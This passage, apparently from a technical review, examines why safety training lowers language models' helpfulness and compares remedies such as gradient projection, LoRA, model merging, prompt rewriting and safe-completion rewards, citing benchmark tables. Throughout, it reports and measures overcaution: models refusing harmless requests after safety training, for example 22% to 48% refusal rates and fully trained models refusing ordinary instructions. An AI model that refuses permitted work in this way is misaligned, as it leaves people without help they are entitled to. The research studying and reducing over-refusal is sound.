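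The test requests should include ambiguous ones, like the question about how much rat poison would kill a dog. If clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests are 4 standard deviations apart, an assistant with its threshold in the middle refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, so it appears to lose almost no usefulness. If harmful and harmless requests that are ambiguous are only 1 standard deviation apart, an assistant with the best balanced threshold refuses 69% of the harmful ones and 31% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent, which is a practical reason to test ambiguous requests. Graders should also give credit for safe partial help on these requests.

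### From a tax to the model's representations

Even a carefully measured tax doesn't show that a model represents safety and usefulness as opposites. The assistants in the threshold example have one danger reading and no direction for helpfulness, yet moving the threshold raises one score and lowers the other. A capability tax can also come from forgetting, shorter reasoning or unfamiliar training text. Young's tax rate measures the squared cosine between directions inside the model, rather than lost capability.

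The absence of an alignment tax is just as inconclusive, because training can improve a model on two aims even when their directions are partly opposed. A model with such directions could therefore pass every test described here.

Comparing Huang and colleagues' three reasoning models could connect the two kinds of evidence. The models share a base model, and each received the same SafeChain data, but their losses on GPQA ranged from 1 to 8 points. If opposed directions cause the tax, the signed cosine between the safety and reasoning directions, measured before safety training, should be lowest in the models that lost most. If the cosines are about the same in all three, the losses more likely differed because the training text suited some models better than others.

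## Changing the training to see whether the conflict shrinks

When training makes a model safer but less useful, a developer can look for the cause by changing one part of the training and running it again. If the tradeoff shrinks when only the update rule changes, the old rule caused part of it. Likewise, if it shrinks when the data contains better answers, the old data caused part of it. A tradeoff that remains after both changes, and also appears in larger models, may come from an intrinsic conflict between safety and usefulness.

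As with alignment taxes, methods have to be compared at equal safety, since a method may have regained helpfulness only by giving up some safety. The gains from different methods also don't necessarily add up. Suppose safety training lowers helpfulness by 10 points. A new update rule alone cuts the loss to 4 points, better data alone cuts it to 3, and the two together cut it to 2. The rule removes 6 points and the data removes 7, but together they remove only 8 because they fix some of the same loss. Only the last 2 points remain unexplained.

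### Projection in two dimensions

Many of the new update rules use projection, which removes the part of one aim's update that would disturb another aim. Suppose a model has two weights, with a helpfulness gradient of (1, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). A small step of size η along the harmlessness gradient raises harmlessness by η and lowers helpfulness by 0.6η. The drop in helpfulness comes from (−0.6, 0), the part that points directly against the helpfulness gradient. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8). A step of η times this vector leaves helpfulness unchanged and still raises harmlessness, by 0.64η.

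For gradients of length 1, projection keeps a share of the gain equal to 1 minus the squared cosine. That share is 96% at a cosine of −0.2, 19% at −0.9 and zero at −1. If the harmlessness gradient were (0.6, 0.8), training on it would also raise helpfulness, but projection would remove that benefit. One-sided projection avoids this by projecting only when the cosine is negative.

Projection can't settle a disagreement between two labels about the same pair of replies. If the helpfulness label ranks full help above a refusal and the harmlessness label ranks the refusal higher, their DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and removing the conflicting part leaves nothing. Adding a third reply can help. In the rat-poison example, both labels would rank safe partial help above the flat refusal, so training on that pair would serve both aims. Update rules are therefore most useful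 for conflicts between different prompts that share the same weights, while conflicts within one prompt need better data.

### Protecting an aim the model has already learned

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied projection to all three aims, training models for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. After the first stage, they split the change in each weight matrix into directions ranked by strength, and confined the next update to directions that the first had hardly used. To decide how many directions to make available, they raised the weakest ones to the average strength of the strongest and checked how much the safety reward changed.

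Their cleanest experiment added projection to three existing methods without changing the data. It used a version of Llama 3, with SafeRLHF data for harmlessness and HelpSteer2 for helpfulness. SPO is another method that trains on the aims in sequence.

| Method | Harmlessness, without → with projection | Helpfulness, without → with projection |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% → 93.8% | 60.2% → 65.7% |
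| MODPO | 48.5% → 79.3% | 68.0% → 71.0% |
| SPO | 71.2% → 92.9% | 61.2% → 67.3% |

Both scores rose every time, so the update rule had caused much of the original tradeoff. Because projection only restricts where an update can go, the gain in helpfulness means ordinary training must have stopped short of the point where one score can rise only if the other falls.

When Lin and colleagues trained for all three aims, the remaining loss in helpfulness depended on the helpfulness data. With HelpSteer2, the projected models scored 4 points (Llama) and 6 points (Mistral 7B) below plain DPO on helpfulness. With UltraFeedback, another dataset of rated replies, they scored about 1 and 3 points above it. Truthfulness stayed within 1.3 points of plain DPO throughout. Because the loss disappeared when the dataset changed, it is unlikely to reflect an intrinsic conflict between the aims.

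Lin and colleagues also varied how many directions the helpfulness update could use. Increasing the number from 12 to 26 lowered harmlessness from 93.8% to 81.3%. Helpfulness barely changed with 14 or more directions, staying between 63.6% and 65.8%.

The mathematics behind the method is weaker than these results. As written, the main theorem limits how much a later update can *raise* the safety score, because it assumes that the score curves upwards. With the sign reversed, it would limit how much the update can lower the score. The theorem also assumes that the protected directions are the ones to which safety is most sensitive, but the method protects the directions in which the first update was largest, which may be different. The tests measured harmlessness as not complying with AdvBench's openly harmful requests and helpfulness as winning comparisons on ordinary instructions, so a model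 could do well on both and still handle ambiguous requests badly.

### Protecting general abilities

Projection can protect skills such as maths as well as an earlier aim. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, did this through the inputs that each layer receives. If K is a matrix whose columns are a layer's inputs on general prompts, then any change Δ to the layer's weights that satisfies

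ΔK = 0

leaves its outputs on those prompts as they were. Suppose a layer with one output receives (1, 0) on every general prompt and (1, 1) on a harmful one. Changing its weights by (0, 2) adds nothing to the output on general prompts and adds 2 on the harmful one.

Niu and colleagues collected inputs from 1,000 prompts about common sense, maths and coding. They then trained two models for safety with GRPO, restricting each update to directions that those inputs barely used. The training used about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and a moderation model supplied the rewards.

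| Test | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| Maths (MATH) | 27.6% → 27.1% | 74.8% → 75.1% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |
| Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

The 3-point drop on AlpacaEval was the largest on any of the seven general benchmarks. For comparison, training Llama with DPO on safety labels cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75.4% to 62.6%.

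DPO differs from this method in more than projection, so two other controls are more informative. Niu and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with and without its KL penalty. The models trained without the penalty became safe but lost a good deal of general ability, while those trained with it kept that ability but gained much less safety. The penalty restricts movement in every direction, including those required for safety, whereas projection restricts it only in directions that would affect the model's responses to general prompts.

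Some tradeoff remained even with this method. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of protected prompts from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety got worse, because more prompts leave fewer unused directions. If a shortage of directions causes the tradeoff, wider models should have more to spare and a smaller tradeoff, but the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

The condition ΔK = 0 holds for a change of any size, whereas a projected gradient is safe only for small steps. But real inputs use almost every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues had to accept directions that were used a little. The protection also extends to new prompts only to the extent that they resemble the sample. None of the seven general benchmarks was designed to measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the result concerns the capability tax more than the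 usefulness tax.

### How long a projected gradient stays safe

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, projected gradients instead of layer inputs. They computed one gradient from examples of helpful replies and another from examples about truthfulness, then removed both directions from every safety update. They tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. These are the scores after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, where higher is better:

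| Test | Qwen: start, ordinary, projected | Llama: start, ordinary, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (StrongReject) | 44.8, 95.5, 97.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 94.5 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 16.0, 65.8, 63.6 | 15.8, 59.4, 45.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3, 51.9, 64.0 | 67.3, 43.3, 57.7 |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 0.3, 3.3 |
| Misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6, 66.9, 72.4 | 46.3, 34.5, 43.7 |

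Qwen recovered nearly all of its ability to follow instructions and lost only 2 points on WildChat, so its trade-off between instruction following and safety seems to have improved. Llama recovered 14 points on instruction following but lost 14 on WildChat and 5 on StrongReject, so part of its recovery came from giving up safety.

The paper's headline figure, an average gain that rises from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen, is a poor guide to this. It averages percentage changes from the starting scores, so tests with very low starting scores dominate. SimpleQA's rise from 0.5 to 3.0 accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues themselves advise readers to rely on the individual tests.

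They also describe their guarantee as local and first-order, and one of their experiments shows this limit. Under plain DPO, Qwen's SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.57. Recomputing the protected directions every five steps brought it back to 3.35, but computing them only once, at the start, left it at 1.50, no better than with no protection. The gradients had evidently changed as the weights moved, much as they do in Springer and colleagues' curvature argument.

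The protection was also specific to the reference data, so protecting helpfulness may not protect honesty. With only the helpfulness direction removed, the SimpleQA score was just 1.94. It was 3.17 with only the truthfulness direction removed, but the model then followed instructions less well than with both removed.

Anyone repeating these experiments should check the weight change as well as the gradient. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can reintroduce the part that projection removed.

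### Projection in reasoning models

The largest model in this line of work has 671 billion parameters. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models from 1.5 billion parameters up to that size, using safety, reasoning and harmless prompts together. They used one-sided projection. If g_s is the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient, the corrected safety gradient is

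g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r.

When the dot product is positive, the second term is zero and the safety gradient stays whole.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching this mechanism off lowered the score on MATH-500 from 93.1% to 90.6% and on LiveCodeBench from 33.7% to 32.5%. It also lowered the safety score of the model's written reasoning on the BSA benchmark from 78.0 to 68.7. The mechanism therefore helped both task performance and safety, though the differences on maths and coding are small enough that they need repeated runs to confirm them.

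Sun, Liu and colleagues say that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. That is nearly true of the 7-billion-parameter model's average over five tests, which was 65.5% before training and 64.8% after. But its LiveCodeBench score fell by 6 points, from 39.8%. Their proof shows that the total loss is at most a sum of second-order terms, one for each training step, but doesn't show that the sum is small. The choice of examples may matter too, because the skills most at risk get the least protection when the method keeps the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, which it does to preserve more of that gradient.

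### Restricting the rank of the update

Using LoRA, a simpler change to the training, may also separate safety from other abilities. LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-8 change responds to only eight directions in the layer's input. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. Each cell gives the scores at the start, after training all the weights, and after LoRA.

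| Model | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1%, 0.1%, 7.8% | 70.4%, 67.2%, 69.5% | 71.2%, 60.4%, 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3%, 0.1%, 0.5% | 54.5%, 9.3%, 53.5% | 45.8%, 32.6%, 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7%, 0.0%, 7.2% | 56.8%, 6.3%, 53.4% | 10.0%, 0.4%, 12.6% |

Llama gives the fairest comparison because both versions were almost perfectly safe. They were trained on the same data, but their MMLU scores differed by 44 points. The fully trained model scored 9.3%, which lost knowledge alone can't explain, since guessing among four options would score 25%. Mou and colleagues read some replies and found that the fully trained models often refused harmless instructions.

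They explain LoRA's advantage geometrically. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the safety update with the eight strongest of the original weights. The largest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. But random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would also have similarities well below 0.1, so LoRA's overlap with the leading directions was about what chance would produce. Those eight directions are also a small part of what each layer uses, and a similarity of 0.4 doesn't show whether an update helps or harms. To test the explanation, researchers could force a LoRA update to overlap with the leading directions and see whether ability falls.

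Low-rank safety updates don't always preserve a model's other abilities. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, Llama's instruction-following score fell to 16.8, compared with 43.3 when all its weights were trained. Their safety data, training stages and tests all differed from those of Mou and colleagues, so the conflicting results could have several causes.

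### Mixing data or merging models

Developers commonly try to keep models from losing general ability during safety training by adding ordinary examples to the safety data. Mou and colleagues combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. The more general data they used, the more ability the models kept and the less safety they gained. Training all of Qwen's weights on a mixture with 12,000 general examples left a jailbreak rate of 16.3% and a maths score of 61.4%, both worse than with LoRA and no general data. Adding general data had mostly traded safety for ability, and a different update rule could do better on both.

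The alternative is to train a separate specialist model for each aim and then merge them. Subtracting the starting model's weights from a specialist's gives a *preference vector* for that aim. A developer can add these vectors to the starting model at any strength, without retraining. If the vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness are (2, 1) and (−1, 2), adding both gives (1, 3), and their changes to the first weight partly cancel. Merging methods differ mainly in how they handle these conflicts. Some average the weights, some drop part of each vector, and others split each specialist's changes into directions and make them perpendicular to the other specialists' directions.

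In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using ten preference datasets and two model families. Their merging method, RESM, beat data mixing by 2–5% and the other merging methods by 1–3%. It gives more weight to unusually large changes, on the assumption that small ones are mostly noise, and chooses how many directions to keep in each layer.

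Another of their experiments suggests that some interference is unrelated to the aims. They merged 3, 6, 9 and then 12 specialist models, adding models trained for the same three aims using different settings. Filtering out noise helped more as the number of models grew. Since the added models introduced no new aims, the extra interference presumably came from incidental differences in training.

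The choice of merging method can matter more than the choice between merging and mixing. In Lin and colleagues' tests with Llama and HelpSteer2, simple averaging (rewarded soups) scored 56.9% on harmlessness and 61.2% on helpfulness. KnOTS, which aligns the specialists' directions before merging them, scored much higher on harmlessness (87.1%) and slightly lower on helpfulness (59.6%). Plain DPO on one aim after another produced a more helpful model than either merging method (72.9%), but a less harmless one (51.9%).

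### Giving the training data more room for good answers

A better update rule can't fully remove the conflict if the training data forces a choice between the aims. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a limit in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* by sampling 16, 32 and 64 replies to each prompt. One automated judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5 and another checked safety. On unsafe prompts, over 30% of replies got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more replies didn't change the pattern.

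The overall pattern could hardly have changed, because every reply came from the same model and extra samples can only improve the *best* reply available. Huang, Lin and colleagues therefore also trained models on the best and worst replies from each set. With 16 samples and the aims trained in sequence, Llama scored 99.8% on harmlessness but only 39.6% on helpfulness, below its starting score of 50%. With 64 samples, it scored 97.5% on harmlessness and 46.4% on helpfulness.

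The researchers conclude that the prompts limit how well a model can serve both aims. But the limit may also lie in the model. If it writes a safe and useful reply once in 1,000 attempts, 64 samples have only a 6% chance of including one. A person or a stronger model would have to attempt the same prompts before anyone could conclude that the prompts are the limit. Training on both aims at once, with 16 samples, gave 99.5% harmlessness and 54.4% helpfulness, which is 15 points more helpfulness than sequential training gave, at nearly the same level of safety.

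Their remedy, called MORA, rewrites the prompts:

1. Find prompts on which the model's replies score badly for one aim, usually helpfulness.
2. Have a language model combine each one with a request that calls for the neglected aim, in several versions.
3. Sample replies to each version, and keep those versions that draw both safe and unsafe replies.
4. Choose the version with the widest gap in helpfulness between its best safe reply and its worst unsafe one, and train on that pair with DPO.

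For example, a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house might be changed to also ask how to choose a secure lock. A model can refuse the first part and answer the second, so a bare refusal is no longer the best reply.

Huang, Lin and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these examples. They used the same models and tests as Lin and colleagues, which allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of change. These are the results for Llama with HelpSteer2:

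| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Plain DPO, original data | 51.9% | 72.9% | 66.5% |
| OrthAlign (new update rule) | 91.3% | 68.8% | 67.7% |
| MORA (new data) | 99.9% | 72.5% | 71.0% |

Either change removed most of the harmlessness gap, so their effects overlap heavily. The new data did so while barely reducing helpfulness. In a separate test, the researchers kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added up to 5,000 of the new ones. Helpfulness rose steadily to 73%, and harmlessness stayed above 97%.

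MORA changes the questions along with the answers, so it can't show that better answers to the original harmful requests existed. It shows that a model trained on mixed requests loses less helpfulness in learning to be harmless than one trained on requests where refusing is enough. Some of the gain may come from the rewriting, since a language model wrote the new prompts. A control with prompts rewritten by the same model, but without a second purpose, would separate the effect of the rewriting from the effect of the added purpose.

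### Rewarding safe partial answers

Developers can also keep the question the same and reward a better reply. OpenAI's safe-completion reward does this by giving unsafe replies zero. Suppose a dangerous request has three possible replies. Full help scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 1 and 8, and safe partial help scores 5 and 8. Adding the scores would rank full help (10) above the refusal (9). Multiplying them gives full help 0, the refusal 8 and partial help 40. With multiplication, helpfulness can't make up for a safety score of 0, but the more helpful of two equally safe replies still scores higher, so training encourages the model to do more than refuse.

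Sun, Liu and colleagues built a similar incentive into SAVeR². One of its four safety rewards favours replies that combine a clear refusal with constructive advice, and a grader checks each reply against a list of safe suggestions written for that prompt. Their main ablation removed the other three rewards but kept this one, so its contribution is unknown.

They did measure the effect of adding harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, with rewards for recognising them as harmless and answering well. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe replies on two safety tests and the share of harmless requests refused on three others were:

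| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SAVeR² without the harmless prompts | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with the harmless prompts | 96.1% | 22.3% |

Adding the harmless prompts more than halved unnecessary refusals but lowered safety by 3 points. As a rough estimate from the threshold model of refusal, counting every safe reply as a refusal, the separation between harmful and harmless requests is 1.7 before training, 2.4 after training without the harmless prompts, and 2.5 with them. By this estimate, safety training made the model better at telling the requests apart, while the harmless prompts mainly made it less cautious. One of the three tests came from the same source as those prompts. Refusals fell less on that test (from 65% to 39%) than on XSTest (from 42% to 10%), so familiarity with the source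 doesn't explain the improvement.

### Testing what remains

Even after projection, mixed data and the reward for constructive advice, this model refused 22% of harmless requests, nearly five times as many as before safety training. The remaining refusals are only weak evidence of an intrinsic conflict, because many of these prompts, including XSTest's, merely sound dangerous, and better training could correct the mistake of refusing them.

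There is little evidence from larger models. Sun, Liu and colleagues' 671-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 98.8% of BSA's prompts, up from 94.6%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Their main results don't include how often it refused harmless requests. In the Qwen2.5 models that Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested, the effect of size depended on the training method. Plain DPO lowered instruction-following by 6.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.2 at 3 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion. With supervised fine-tuning, the losses at those sizes were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. Because the loss shrank with size under DPO but not under supervised fine-tuning, it can't be a fixed consequence of the aims themselves.

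A better test would combine the two changes by training models with an ordinary and a projected update rule, each on the original data and on data with better answers. Researchers would repeat this with several model sizes and amounts of safety training. They would also project out random directions that remove an equally large part of each update, to check whether smaller updates alone explain the benefit. Most of the test requests should be ambiguous, and people should judge the replies, because automated judges may have the same bias toward refusals as the reward. If every model's reply to a request still falls short on helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and careful writers can't do better, the remaining conflict probably comes from the request itself.
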